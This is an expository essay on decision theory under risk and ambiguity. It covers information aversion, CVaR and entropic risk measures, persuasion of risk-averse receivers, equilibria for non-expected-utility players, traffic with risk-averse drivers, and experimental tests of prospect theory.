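Wakker's argument does not assume dynamic consistency. The agent chooses B after the news because she prefers it then. She foresees this but cannot bind herself to choose A, and if she could, the news would do her no harm. The argument does assume that the news is free, leaves her desires unchanged and affects her beliefs only through the facts it contains. Wakker admits that this can look circular, since a defender of independence could explain any refusal of the news by saying that one of these conditions had failed.

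Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, notes that Wakker's argument requires a single event to affect both options. If a separate throw of a die determined the outcome of each option, the results could help the agent choose, and she might want to know them. So Wakker's result does not show that she is averse to information in general.

David Kelsey, commenting alongside Sobel, described someone who may carry a gene that would kill her at around 40, and who might decline a test for it even if the result could not change anything she does. Wakker replied that if the result affected neither her actions nor her utilities, she should be indifferent to taking the test. If she would live in dread, the dread belongs in the description of the outcomes. This is a good answer for the gene example, but it does not help the Value-at-Risk agent, who does not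 dread the news.

Wald's maximin rule is an exception, because choosing the action with the best worst case after each signal never gives a lower overall worst case than using one action throughout. Maximin violates independence only by ranking some mixtures equal when independence requires ranking one higher. Wakker's framework includes a continuity condition that maximin does not satisfy.

Irving LaValle, another commentator, pointed out that an agent who violates independence cannot cut off a decision tree at a convenient point and replace what follows with a single value. To trust her first choice, she would need a tree that included everything she will ever care about.

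### Sets of beliefs and rectangularity

Similar problems arise for an agent with a set of beliefs. Suppose Ellsberg's urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow, and she considers every mix of black and yellow possible. She bets on black or red, and wins if the ball is yellow or the colour she bet on. Winning has utility 1. Before the draw, her worst-case expected utility is 2/3 if she bets on black and 1/3 if she bets on red, so she plans to bet on black.

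Now she learns that the ball is not yellow, and updates every distribution in her set by Bayes's rule. The probability of red ranges from 1/3, if the urn has no yellow balls, to 1, if it has no black ones. The lowest probability is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so she bets on red. If she foresees this, she will value the whole arrangement at 1/3 with the news and 2/3 without it.

The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009, on the basis of such problems, that aversion to ambiguity is irrational. Their critics answered that an ambiguity-averse agent may have a good reason to avoid information. Bradley and Stefánsson report Marciano Siniscalchi's reply that "information aversion" is a misleading name, because the agent does not dislike information as such. If she lets a fair coin choose her colour in a bet on a two-colour urn, learning how the coin landed before she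 commits to the bet would take away her guaranteed 50% chance of winning. Bradley and Stefánsson add that if it is reasonable to prefer known chances, treating this behaviour as evidence of irrationality assumes what it is meant to prove.

Bradley and Stefánsson defend the three-colour case differently. Before the draw, a bet on black or yellow has a known 2/3 chance of winning. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, that chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so if she cares about known chances, she has a reason to change her mind. Bradley and Stefánsson would keep consequentialism here and give up reduction. They follow the philosopher Brian Hill, who argues that expecting such news puts her in a different position from someone who makes a single choice. This makes her change of mind understandable, though by her initial ranking she would still have done better without the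 news.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed restricting the set of beliefs instead. A set is rectangular if one can take the probabilities of the signals from any member, take the updated belief after each signal from any other member, and always get a distribution that is already in the set. The lowest expected utility can then be worked out in stages:

min over P in C of Σ P(s) × (lowest expected utility after s).

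The worst belief after each signal is now also part of the worst case at the start, so the agent carries out her best plan. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) note that rectangularity allows economists to define preferences recursively and solve models by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last choice. They looked for a similar condition in the smooth ambiguity model, where the agent averages over the possible distributions instead of taking the worst, and found that it holds in fewer situations than one might expect.

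In Ellsberg's urn, a rectangular set of beliefs must include distributions that the agent knows are wrong. She knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. One distribution in her original set gives a probability of 1/3 that the ball is not yellow, and another gives a probability of 1/3 that it is red if it is not yellow. A rectangular set must also include their combination, which gives red a probability of 1/9, and other combinations raise it as high as 1. With this larger set, the plan to bet on black is worth 0 and the plan to bet on red is worth 1/3. She is now consistent, but she no longer makes the choices that the set of beliefs was meant to explain. Rectangularity fits better when her ignorance about each stage is separate, as when she draws from a new urn each time.

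### Nested CVaR and the entropic measure

An agent can also apply CVaR in stages. Under this rule, called nested CVaR, she computes the CVaR of what follows each signal, then takes the CVaR of those values. In the tree with the sure 55, the gamble is worth 60 after either signal, and therefore also at the start. She plans to gamble, does so, and has no reason to avoid the signal. She can multiply each probability by at most 1/α at each stage, so her set of beliefs is rectangular.

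The drawback is that the result is no longer the average of the worst α share of final payoffs. Suppose α = 50% and the agent gets 100 unless two fair coins both land tails, in which case she gets nothing. The ordinary CVaR is 50. But if she sees the coins one at a time, nested CVaR gives 0. After a first tail, the worst half of the remaining outcomes pays 0, so the CVaR at that point is 0. A first tail is itself the worst half of the first stage, so the overall value is also 0. If there are ten coins and she gets nothing only when all ten land tails, the nested value is still 0, although the chance of getting nothing is less than one in a thousand.

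The value therefore depends on both the final lottery and how gradually she learns the outcome, so she gives up reduction. Nested CVaR is also not always the more cautious rule, since it gives 60 instead of 48 in the first tree. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, cites experimental evidence that people are more risk-averse when they see a risk resolve gradually. Nested CVaR matches this evidence in the coin example but not in the first tree.

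The entropic measure avoids the conflict between stages and totals. Let c(s) be the certainty equivalent after signal s for the agent with utility −exp(−x/50). Since exp(−c(s)/50) is the mean of exp(−x/50) after that signal,

−50 ln Σ P(s) exp(−c(s)/50) = −50 ln E[exp(−x/50)].

The left-hand side is the lottery's value calculated in stages, and the right-hand side is its value calculated all at once. The mean and the worst payoff also pass this test. The entropic measure approaches the mean when 50 is replaced by a very large number, and the worst payoff when it is replaced by a positive number very close to zero.

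Blier-Wong and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer that, within a class of rules that includes CVaR, the entropic measure is the only kind that is time-consistent and depends only on the lottery. They also derive the measure from an axiom they call Fair-Coin Independence. If a fair coin replaces each of two losses with the same third loss half the time, their ranking must not change. In this class, only the mean satisfies both this axiom and positive homogeneity, so CVaR, which is positively homogeneous, fails the axiom. The entropic measure ranks actions exactly as exponential utility does, so both results select a form of expected utility.

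### Planning over many steps

Computer scientists and engineers often model long sequences of choices as Markov decision processes. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. If she maximises her expected total payoff, she can work backwards and summarise everything that follows a state in one number.

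Planning backwards does not work directly for the CVaR of her total payoff, because the best action can depend on what she has already won or lost. But for a fixed b, the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is an expected utility, so she can plan backwards if she keeps a running total of her payoffs. She can then repeat the calculation for other values of b and choose the plan that gives the best result.

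The method requires her to be resolute and keep the b she chose at the start. In the tree with the sure 55, the best initial b is 55. With that b, the gamble after the risky signal is worth 55 − 11/0.5 = 33, which is less than 55, so she refuses it. If she chose b again after the signal, she would set it at 100, value the gamble at 60 and accept. It is easy to program a machine to keep b fixed, but that does not show that the original b is still right after the signal.

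Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, study agents who apply prospect theory to the distribution of final payoffs. In the main model, the agent receives a reward for the first target state she reaches. They prove that she can achieve the best value with a strategy that ignores the past, but may have to randomise. This is consistent with prospect theory, under which an agent can prefer a coin toss between two options to either option. Their algorithm computes the value to any precision, in time that may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If the agent has no choices to make, polynomial time is enough.

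Earlier work used a nested version that applies prospect theory at every step, and proved that its algorithms converge only under restrictive conditions. Brihaye and colleagues instead judge a whole strategy from the starting state, so a person who recalculated the decision weights halfway through might want to abandon the strategy.

### What would settle the dispute

Both sides can accept the theorems but disagree about whether an agent who violates independence has a good reason to give up one of the premises. Machina regards consequentialism as essentially independence applied to sequences of choices, so critics of such agents need an argument for consequentialism that someone who rejects independence could accept. The strongest argument is that violating consequentialism leaves the agent worse off by her own standards.

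*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies with a dilemma. If an agent values features of whole lotteries for their own sake, as Buchak's theory allows, critics cannot show that her sequence of choices is irrational just by pointing to the payoffs. If she values those features only as a means to good outcomes, she can avoid the harmful choices without adopting expected utility.

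Defenders of CVaR would have to explain why the agent should value the gamble at 48 before the signal and at 60 after either signal. A bank's need to set aside capital in advance would explain it, but a person who cares only about her final payoff seems to have no such reason. She could commit to refusing the gamble after the risky signal, but she would still have to explain why her ranking before the signal should count for more than her ranking after it.

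The size of these inconsistencies in practice also matters. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) studied people who divide their money between consumption and investments. They found exact conditions under which such people can be consistent over time, treat risk separately from time and be indifferent to when risks resolve. Departures of plausible size from these conditions can produce surprisingly small inconsistencies. Similar estimates for agents who use CVaR or Value-at-Risk would show whether sums like the 7 and the 130 in the examples are typical or arise only in trees built to produce them.

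## Persuasion and games between players who use these rules

Someone who controls what an agent learns can steer her choices without lying to her. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced the standard model of this, Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. A sender and a receiver start with the same belief about the state, called the prior. The sender commits to a signalling scheme, which fixes the probability of each signal in each state. He then observes the state and sends a signal according to the scheme. The receiver knows the scheme, updates her belief by Bayes's rule and takes the action she values most. A single signal can move her belief in any direction, but her updated beliefs, weighted by the probabilities of the signals, must average to the prior.

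Suppose a broker earns a commission whenever his client picks action B over action A. A pays 30 for certain, while B pays −100 in a disaster and 60 otherwise. The prior probability of a disaster is 30%. A risk-neutral client accepts B only if that probability is at most 18.75%, so without further information she picks A. If the broker always reveals whether there will be a disaster, she picks B 70% of the time. He does better by recommending B whenever there will be no disaster, and also in 54% of the cases where there will be one. The probability of a disaster when he recommends B is then 18.75%, so she follows the recommendation and picks B 86% of the time overall.

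If the client follows another rule and accepts B up to a probability t, the broker can get her to pick B with probability 0.7/(1 − t).

| Client's rule | Highest acceptable probability of disaster | How often she picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.75% | 86% |
| Value-at-Risk, α = 10% | 10% | 78% |
| Mean − standard deviation | 2.7% | 72% |
| Conditional Value-at-Risk, α = 10% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Maximin | 0 | 70% |

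The client's caution protects her here. If she follows Value-at-Risk but the broker uses the scheme designed for a risk-neutral client, his recommendation leaves the probability of a disaster above her limit, so she never picks B.

Chen proved that with two states and two actions, having a CVaR receiver changes only the threshold, and two signals are still enough. With more states or actions, the form of the best scheme can also change.

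### Why one signal per action can be too few

Under expected utility, a sender never needs more signals than the receiver has actions. Suppose two signals both lead the receiver to choose a. If the sender replaces them with a single signal, her new belief is a mixture of the two old ones. Her choice region for a is convex, so she still chooses a. The sender can merge signals like this until each action has one, so that each signal amounts to a recommendation. Economists call this the revelation principle. It can fail when choice regions are not convex.

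Anunrojwong and colleagues illustrate the failure with four equally likely states, numbered 0 to 3. The receiver can act or decline, and the sender always wants her to act. Her utility is max(μ₀, μ₁, μ₂) − 2/3 from acting, where μᵢ is the probability she assigns to state i, and 0 from declining. She therefore acts only if she is at least two-thirds sure of one of states 0, 1 and 2. Under the prior she declines. If the sender reveals the state, she acts in three of the four states.

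He can make her act every time with three signals. In states 0, 1 and 2 he sends the signal with the same number, and in state 3 he picks one of the three at random. After any signal, she assigns probability 3/4 to the state with that number and 1/4 to state 3, so she acts. If he merged the three signals into a single "act" signal, she would learn nothing and decline.

With two signals, he can make her act at most 3/8 of the time. A signal that persuades her must raise the probability of some state to at least 2/3. That state has a prior probability of 1/4, so the signal can occur with probability at most (1/4)/(2/3) = 3/8. Only one of the two signals can persuade her, because if both did, their probabilities would add up to at most 3/4 instead of 1.

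The nonlinearity could come from a further choice, as with the customer who had to tell a friend when she would be free. For example, acting might mean buying a machine and then setting it for state 0, 1 or 2, with a gain of 1/3 if the setting is right and a loss of 2/3 if it is wrong. An expected-utility maximiser would then have the utility above. The revelation principle holds again once the sender also recommends a setting.

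### Optimising over mixtures of beliefs

The sender's problem looks hard, because he must choose the signals as well as their probabilities. Anunrojwong and colleagues simplify it by leaving the signals out at first. Let t(ω, a) be the probability that the state is ω and the receiver takes a, let v(ω, a) be the sender's payoff, and let μ* be the prior. He maximises

Σ t(ω, a) v(ω, a), summed over all states and actions,

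subject to two conditions. For each state, the numbers t(ω, a) must add up to μ*(ω). For each action that she ever takes, the distribution of the state given that she takes it must lie in the convex hull of that action's choice region, which is the set of all mixtures of beliefs in the region.

The second condition uses the hull because the receiver may take action a after several signals. Each resulting belief is in the choice region, but their average may not be. In the four-state example, the prior is the average of three beliefs at which she acts, so it is in the hull, even though she would decline at the prior itself. When the sender wants the same action in every state, he can get it every time if and only if the prior is in that action's hull. Under expected utility, the hull is the choice region itself, so he can get the action every time only if she would have taken it without his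 signals.

After solving this convex programme, the sender recovers the signals by splitting each average into beliefs from the corresponding region. Carathéodory's theorem implies that he needs no more signals per action than there are states. Kamenica and Gentzkow's argument, which also holds for risk-conscious receivers, shows that the total number of signals need not exceed the number of states. The per-action limits can add up to less than the number of states when there are many states and few actions with complicated regions.

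The programme becomes linear when the receiver has two actions, the sender always prefers one of them, and the beliefs at which the receiver declines that action form a convex set. This set is convex under both mean minus standard deviation and CVaR when the other action has a fixed value. The sender then needs only signals that reveal the state and signals that leave the receiver unsure between exactly two states.

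### Telling customers how long they will wait

Anunrojwong and colleagues apply this to their queue, where a customer joins if her mean wait plus 2.5 standard deviations is at most 7.5. Customers arrive at random, with an average of 0.95 arriving in the time it takes to serve one. Only the operator can see the queue, and he wants as many customers as possible to join. Each customer he persuades makes the queue longer for those who follow, so his scheme also affects the prior. The programme therefore needs an extra condition to keep the scheme and the prior consistent.

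The best scheme has four signals for joining and one for leaving.

| Signal | People ahead (probability) | Mean wait | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join 1 | 0 (76%) or 4 (24%) | 1.97 | 2.21 |
| Join 2 | 0 (59%) or 3 (41%) | 2.24 | 2.10 |
| Join 3 | 1 (64%) or 3 (36%) | 2.72 | 1.91 |
| Join 4 | 2 (93%) or 3 (7%) | 3.07 | 1.77 |
| Leave | 4 (76%) or 5 (24%) | 5.24 | – |

Each pair of queue lengths lies within the pair above it. Anunrojwong and colleagues call this nesting a sandwich structure. The mean wait rises and the standard deviation falls from one joining signal to the next, so the customer is always just willing to join. The operator could simply announce the mean wait, since it identifies the signal.

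A customer who could see three people ahead of her would leave. Under this scheme, she always joins when there are three and sometimes when there are four. She gains nothing from the operator's information by her own measure, because every signal to join leaves her indifferent between joining and leaving.

### Receivers who use CVaR

The last section's example with α = 50% shows how merging fails for CVaR. The gamble was worth 60 after either signal but 48 without one, and the alternative was a sure 55. A sender who wants the receiver to gamble must therefore use two different signals, even though the receiver gambles after either one.

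Chen restores a form of the revelation principle using the linear functions that make up CVaR, one for each possible value of b in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The sender labels each signal with an action and the linear function that is highest at the belief the signal produces. In the example, the labels are "gamble, b = 100" after the risky signal and "gamble, b = 60" after the safe one. The sender can merge signals with the same label without changing the receiver's action, because the beliefs they produce lie in the same convex piece of the region where the receiver chooses that action.

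The best scheme is then the solution of a linear programme. With m states and L linear functions, the programme has mL variables and at most m + L² constraints, not counting the requirement that no variable be negative. The four-action problem has nine such functions, one for each distinct payoff of each action, so its programme has 36 variables and at most 85 constraints. Such programmes are solvable in polynomial time.

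The same method works for any rule whose value is the highest of a given list of linear functions. Chen also proved that the problem becomes NP-hard if a compact description replaces the list. In the proof, each function corresponds to a group of K mutually linked points in a network, and finding such a group is a well-known hard problem. The problem remains NP-hard even with only two actions and equally likely states, so the difficulty comes from searching for the right function rather than from nonlinearity itself.

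The optimal schemes often leave the receiver indifferent, so a small error about her beliefs or α could reverse her choice. Chen therefore gives an approximate method that keeps only recommendations that beat every alternative by a positive margin. A sender who is unsure of the receiver's attitude to risk would probably prefer such a scheme, even if it persuades her less often.

### Signals with an unknown code

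When the receiver holds a set of beliefs, the sender can also use an ambiguous device, as in work by Beauchêne, Li and Li that Anunrojwong and colleagues describe. The receiver knows several ways in which the device might produce its signals but has no probabilities for them. Each signal leaves her with several updated beliefs, and she judges each action by the belief under which it does worst.

For example, suppose two states are equally likely, and she can take either a bet with utility 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, or a sure 0.4. The sender wants her to take the sure 0.4. With ordinary signals he succeeds at most five times in six, because she takes it only if her belief in the first state is at most 0.4. Now suppose he announces "red" in one state and "blue" in the other but does not reveal which colour stands for which state. After "red", one reading of the code makes the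 first state certain and the other makes it impossible. The bet's worst-case value is therefore 0, so she takes the sure 0.4, and the same reasoning applies after "blue".

Ignoring the announcement would have been worth 0.5 to her, so she has the same reason to refuse free information as the agents in the last section. Her reaction to a code she cannot read is hard to defend. If she thought the two readings equally likely, neither colour would change her belief. Anunrojwong and colleagues stress that their sender achieves full persuasion without such ambiguity, through the receiver's nonlinear response to a single belief.

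The method also extends to public announcements, after which a group of people play a game. It treats the group as one receiver and the equilibrium they play as the receiver's action. This requires the game to have an equilibrium, which is not guaranteed when players violate the independence axiom.

### A game without an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. A strategy may be mixed, meaning the player chooses her action at random with fixed probabilities. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has such an equilibrium if the players maximise expected utility.

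Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, give a short proof that shows what the result needs. Let each player move from her current strategy x to the strategy z that maximises

V(z) − ‖z − x‖²,

where V(z) is the value of z to her, given what the others do, and ‖z − x‖ is the distance between the strategies. If V is concave in her own probabilities, the best z is unique and changes continuously as the players' strategies change. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a set of strategies from which nobody moves, and this is an equilibrium. If V is convex instead, her best reply can jump from one action to another without passing through the mixtures in between.

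Risk-averse players often have a convex V. Mean minus standard deviation and CVaR are both convex in the probabilities, while mean plus variance, which suits a risk-seeking player, is concave. Nash's theorem therefore extends to some risk-seeking players but not to many risk-averse ones.

Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, gave a simple game that has no equilibrium. Column pays Row the amount in the table.

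| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | 0 |
| Down | 0 | 2 |

Suppose Column maximises his mean payoff, and Row values a gamble at the mean of the worse of two independent draws, the rule with w(p) = p². If Column plays Left with probability l, Up is worth l² to Row and Down is worth 2(1 − l)². When l is about 0.586, both are worth about 0.343, but choosing between them with a fair coin is worth only about 0.293. Row's value is strictly convex in her own probabilities for every l, so she never randomises. No pair of strategies is stable, because Column's best reply to Up is Right, Row's best reply to Right is Down, Column's to Down is Left, and Row's to Left is Up.

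If the payoff for Down and Right were 1 instead of 2, it would be an equilibrium for both players to choose at random with equal probability. Row would then have a 50% chance of winning 1 whatever she did, so randomising would add no risk.

This exception is very rare. *Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts* (Brautbar, Kearns and Syed, 2010) considers two-player games whose payoffs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. If the players trade off mean against variance in any of several common ways, the probability that such a game has an equilibrium in which either player randomises is zero. A player randomises only if doing so leaves both her mean and her variance unchanged, which almost never happens with random payoffs. Fiat and Papadimitriou reached a similar conclusion for risk-averse players in almost all games. Equilibria without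 randomising may still exist, but about 37% of large random games have none. Even approximate equilibria may not exist. In some versions of Crawford's game, whatever strategies the players choose, at least one of them can gain roughly 10% of the total value by switching to another.

Fiat and Papadimitriou also argued that deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium for such players is NP-complete. Mavronicolas and Monien (2015), in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, report that this proof had gaps and errors, which Fiat and Papadimitriou acknowledged. They prove that the problem is strongly NP-hard for two players who minimise the mean of their cost plus a multiple of its variance or standard deviation. They also identify nonlinear rules under which every game has an equilibrium. These rules are certainty equivalents, so they rank gambles as expected utility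 does.

### Equilibrium in beliefs

To repair this, Crawford treats a mixed strategy as one player's belief about what the other will do. Nash's definition requires Row to be as uncertain about her own action as Column is, but Column can be unsure what Row will do even if Row has decided. Crawford defines an equilibrium in beliefs as a pair of beliefs, one about each player, in which each player is expected to use only best replies, though the beliefs may spread probability over several of them.

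In the example, Row believes that Column will play Left with probability 0.586, and Column believes that Row will play Up with probability 2/3. Row values Up and Down equally, and Column expects to lose 2/3 whether he plays Left or Right, so each can pick an action without tossing a coin. If Row maximised her mean payoff instead of being cautious, she would have to believe that Column will play Left with probability 2/3, but Column's belief about her would stay the same.

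Crawford proved that an equilibrium in beliefs exists in every finite game whose players have continuous preferences. If no player dislikes mixing, equilibrium in beliefs is the same as Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers CVaR and mean minus standard deviation, but not Value-at-Risk, because its value can jump as probabilities change. Fiat and Papadimitriou note that some games also have no Nash equilibrium when players use a quantile rule.

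The definition also answers the complaint that business people do not toss coins to decide. But it predicts less, because it fixes what the players believe and leaves open which of their best replies they choose. It also assumes that the beliefs are common knowledge. If Column could work out that Row always plays Up, the equilibrium would no longer hold.

Players who follow prospect theory like some kinds of randomising and dislike others. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (2020) therefore separates a player's own randomising from her opponents' uncertainty about her strategy. A black-box strategy is a random choice of action that she adopts as a whole, and her opponents may not know which one she has adopted. In a mixed black-box equilibrium, her opponents assign positive probability only to black-box strategies that are best replies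 for her. Checking for such an equilibrium requires only the overall probabilities of her actions implied by her opponents' uncertainty. Crawford's definition has the same structure, and his existence theorem applies here if the reference point is fixed and the weighting functions are continuous.

A mediator can also do the randomising. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws an action for each player and privately tells her which one to take, and no player has a reason to disobey. Brautbar and colleagues observe that a correlated equilibrium always exists when every player's value is convex in her own probabilities, because she faces no uncertainty about her own action when she decides. In Crawford's game, the mediator can draw Up with probability 2/3 and, independently, Left with probability 0.586. In some games, correlating the recommendations can make every player better off than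 in any equilibrium in beliefs.

Convexity matters for this result. Fiat and Papadimitriou point out that, under Hurwicz's rule with equal weights on the best and worst payoffs, Crawford's game has no correlated equilibrium either.

### Traffic when drivers dislike variable delays

With a large number of drivers, nobody needs to randomise, because the share of drivers on each road takes the place of a probability. The rule used by Anunrojwong and colleagues' queueing customer also appears in traffic research by Evdokia Nikolova and Nicolas Stier-Moses, and by Thanasis Lianeas and co-authors. They study, among other things, how much average travel times rise when drivers care about variability as well as the mean. The ratio of the average travel time with these drivers to the average with drivers who care only about the mean is called the price of risk aversion.

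Suppose that a motorway takes 20 minutes on average, whatever the traffic, with a variance of 20. A back road has no variability and takes 30 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. If drivers are risk-neutral, two thirds of them take the back road, and every trip averages 20 minutes. If they instead judge each road by its mean plus half its variance, the motorway scores 30, so everyone takes the back road and each trip takes 30 minutes. The average trip is then 1.5 times as long as it is with risk-neutral drivers, and this ratio is called the price of risk aversion.

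The drivers do not simply trade the extra ten minutes for reliability. By their own standard, the risk-neutral split would have left most of them better off and nobody worse off, since the third on the motorway would still bear a cost of 30 but the rest would bear only 20.

For parallel roads, the ratio can't be higher than 1 + γκ, where γ is the weight on variance and κ is the highest ratio of variance to mean on any road. In the example, γ is 0.5 and κ is 1, so the bound is exactly 1.5. The proof compares the two traffic patterns:

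1. The total traffic is the same in both, so some road that risk-neutral drivers use carries no more traffic when drivers are risk-averse.
2. With no more traffic, that road's mean time is at most L, the time of every risk-neutral trip. Its cost to a risk-averse driver is therefore at most (1 + γκ)L.
3. No risk-averse driver accepts a higher cost than this road offers, and her mean time is never more than her cost.

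For larger networks with one origin and one destination, Nikolova, Stier-Moses and Lianeas replace γκ with ηγκ. The factor η depends on the road layout and can grow with the number of junctions, but the bound does not depend on how quickly roads become congested.

Variance is easier to work with here because the variances of independent delays add along a route, while standard deviations do not. A driver who penalises standard deviation must therefore know how variable the first part of her trip is to compare two ways of completing it.

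## What experiments show about how people choose

Traffic models assume that drivers dislike variable delays in a particular way, and persuasion models assume that the sender knows which rule the receiver follows. Researchers test which rules people actually follow by asking them to price gambles or choose between them, usually for small stakes or none.

### What people will pay for a gamble

The 1992 estimates of prospect theory come from 25 graduate students, who each received $25 regardless of their answers. The table compares two of their median prices with the prices each rule implies, using α = 10%, β = 1 and the 1992 median parameters.

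| | 5% chance of $100 | 95% chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Students' median price | $14 | $78 |
| Mean | $5 | $95 |
| Maximin | $0 | $0 |
| Mean − standard deviation | −$17 | $73 |
| Value-at-Risk | $0 | $100 |
| Conditional Value-at-Risk | $0 | $50 |
| Prospect theory | $10 | $77 |

Maximin, mean minus standard deviation and CVaR never value a gamble above its mean, so no choice of α or β can produce the $14. Value-at-Risk can only give $0 or $100 for either gamble. At these settings, all four cautious rules rank a certain loss of $90 above a 95% chance of losing $100, whereas the students preferred the gamble.

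Prospect theory does well partly because Tversky and Kahneman chose its curves to fit these students' answers. A harder test is whether other people make the choices on which the theory was based. Ruggeri and co-authors (2020) put Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. They replicated the original result for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons that bear on the theory, though the effects were generally weaker than in 1979. The choices were therefore not peculiar to the original samples. But the stakes were again imaginary, and even when most people choose the predicted option on a question, most individuals may not follow the formula.

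People are also cautious with real money. Justin Sydnor found in 2010 that a typical buyer of home insurance paid about $100 a year to lower the deductible, the part of a claim that the household pays itself, from $1,000 to $500. Fewer than 5% of households claimed in a year, so the extra cover was worth less than $25 on average. If utility is linear over such sums, these buyers gave a 5% chance a weight of at least 20%. CVaR implies that weight when α is 25%, and mean minus standard deviation gives the same price when β is about 0.7. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters implies a price of about $41 if buyers count the premium as a loss. Several rules can explain why people pay much more than the average loss to avoid a modest one.

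### Does an outcome's rank matter?

The 1979 and 1992 versions of prospect theory give the same value to a gamble that pays either a single gain or nothing, so prices like those above cannot distinguish between them. *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Bernheim and Sprenger, 2020) used gambles with three outcomes instead.

Suppose a gamble pays $24 with probability 0.3, $18 with probability 0.3 and X with probability 0.4. The experimenter raises the $24 to $29 and finds how far the $18 must fall to leave the participant indifferent between the old and new gambles. The size of that fall depends on the weight of the $24 relative to that of the $18. If X drops from $31 to $22, the $24 becomes the best outcome instead of the second best. Under cumulative prospect theory, its weight then rises from 0.164 to 0.318, so the $18 should have to fall much further. If each probability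 has its own weight regardless of rank, as in the 1979 version of prospect theory, changing X makes no difference.

In *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) ran seven versions of this test with 697 online participants. The table compares the mean answers from the first version with those that the 1992 parameters imply.

| X | Mean answer | Predicted, weights depend on rank | Predicted, separate weights |
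|---|---|---|---|
| $31 | $4.35 | $1.70 | $4.70 |
| $22 | $4.27 | $3.20 | $4.70 |
| $3 | $4.25 | $9.40 | $4.70 |

In the 2020 experiment, changing an outcome's rank altered the relative weights by at most 3%, whereas a standard calibration predicted changes of 22% to 46%. Expected utility also predicts no change, but the same participants responded to changes in probability in a way that implies curved weights, which expected utility does not allow.

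Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, argued that the procedure captured heuristics rather than preferences. For example, participants might cross out X because it is the same before and after the change. The 2022 study therefore included tasks in which X differed by $1 between the two gambles. Participants responded to the $1 difference, but their average answers still did not depend on rank. Larger stakes also made little difference. With outcomes four times as large and real payments, answers in one version shifted when X passed the middle outcome, but in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. The versions with outcomes 16 times as large used hypothetical choices.

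In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, Wakker also objected that the experiment could not identify weights and utilities separately, and that the paper used the wrong formula for the 1979 theory. Bernheim and Sprenger replied in 2023, and Wakker (2024) argued that their reply contained fallacies and miscitations.

The 1979 version fails another of Bernheim and Sprenger's tests. They took a gamble with a chance p of winning some sum and split that chance into two halves, one paying slightly more and the other slightly less. The separate weights of the 1979 version imply a clearly higher price for the split gamble, and rank-dependent weights imply almost no change, but the price fell. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike gambles with more outcomes because they are harder to understand, an effect that neither version of the theory includes.

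Other data are more favorable to rank dependence. Gonzalez and Wu (2022), in *Composition rules in original and cumulative prospect theory*, estimated people's curves from two-outcome gambles and used them to predict prices for three-outcome gambles. Both versions predicted well, though the cumulative version's predictions were slightly too low and the original's slightly too high. Barberis, Mukherjee and Wang found in 2016 that shares whose monthly returns over the past five years looked attractive under cumulative prospect theory later earned less, as if investors had overpaid for a small chance of a large gain. Bernheim and Sprenger acknowledge that weighting each probability separately can't easily explain this, because it gives 60 equally likely months the same weight.

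People's choices may not follow one formula in every task. Peterson and co-authors (2021) collected online participants' choices between nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and used machine learning to search for the functions that best predicted those choices. Their most successful interpretable model still used utilities and decision weights, but it switched between two utility functions and two weighting functions depending on the pair. If that is right, the weight a person gives to a 5% chance varies with the gambles, and estimates from one set of gambles may not predict choices in another.

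### Quantiles, dominance and coin tosses

De Castro and colleagues fitted a quantile rule and expected utility to the same people's choices between lotteries. The quantile rule fitted better for roughly a third to a half of the people. That is a large share for a rule that ignores the size of losses in the tail, but the comparison doesn't show whether CVaR or prospect theory would describe these people even better.

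Mean minus standard deviation makes a more distinctive prediction, which is that people will sometimes choose a dominated lottery. Tversky and Kahneman reported a case in 1986. They offered 124 people two lotteries, each with a 90% chance of nothing:

| | Other outcomes |
|---|---|
| First | 6% chance of winning $45, 1% of winning $30, 3% of losing $15 |
| Second | 7% chance of winning $45, 1% of losing $10, 2% of losing $15 |

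The second lottery dominates the first, but 58% of people chose the first. Ranking the lotteries by mean minus β times standard deviation also favors the first when β is above about 0.52. Tversky and Kahneman then listed the outcomes so that each one in the second lottery appeared beside an outcome in the first that was no better. All 88 people in another group chose the second. The distributions had not changed, so a rule based only on the mean and standard deviation cannot explain why the preference for the first lottery vanished, whereas a failure to notice dominance can.

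Few people violate dominance when it is easy to see. According to the research blog Data Colada, only about 3% of participants in earlier pricing experiments gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of a prize above a 90% chance of the same prize. The students valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, which also contradicts the mean-standard deviation rule, since that rule gives the chance a negative value when β is 1.

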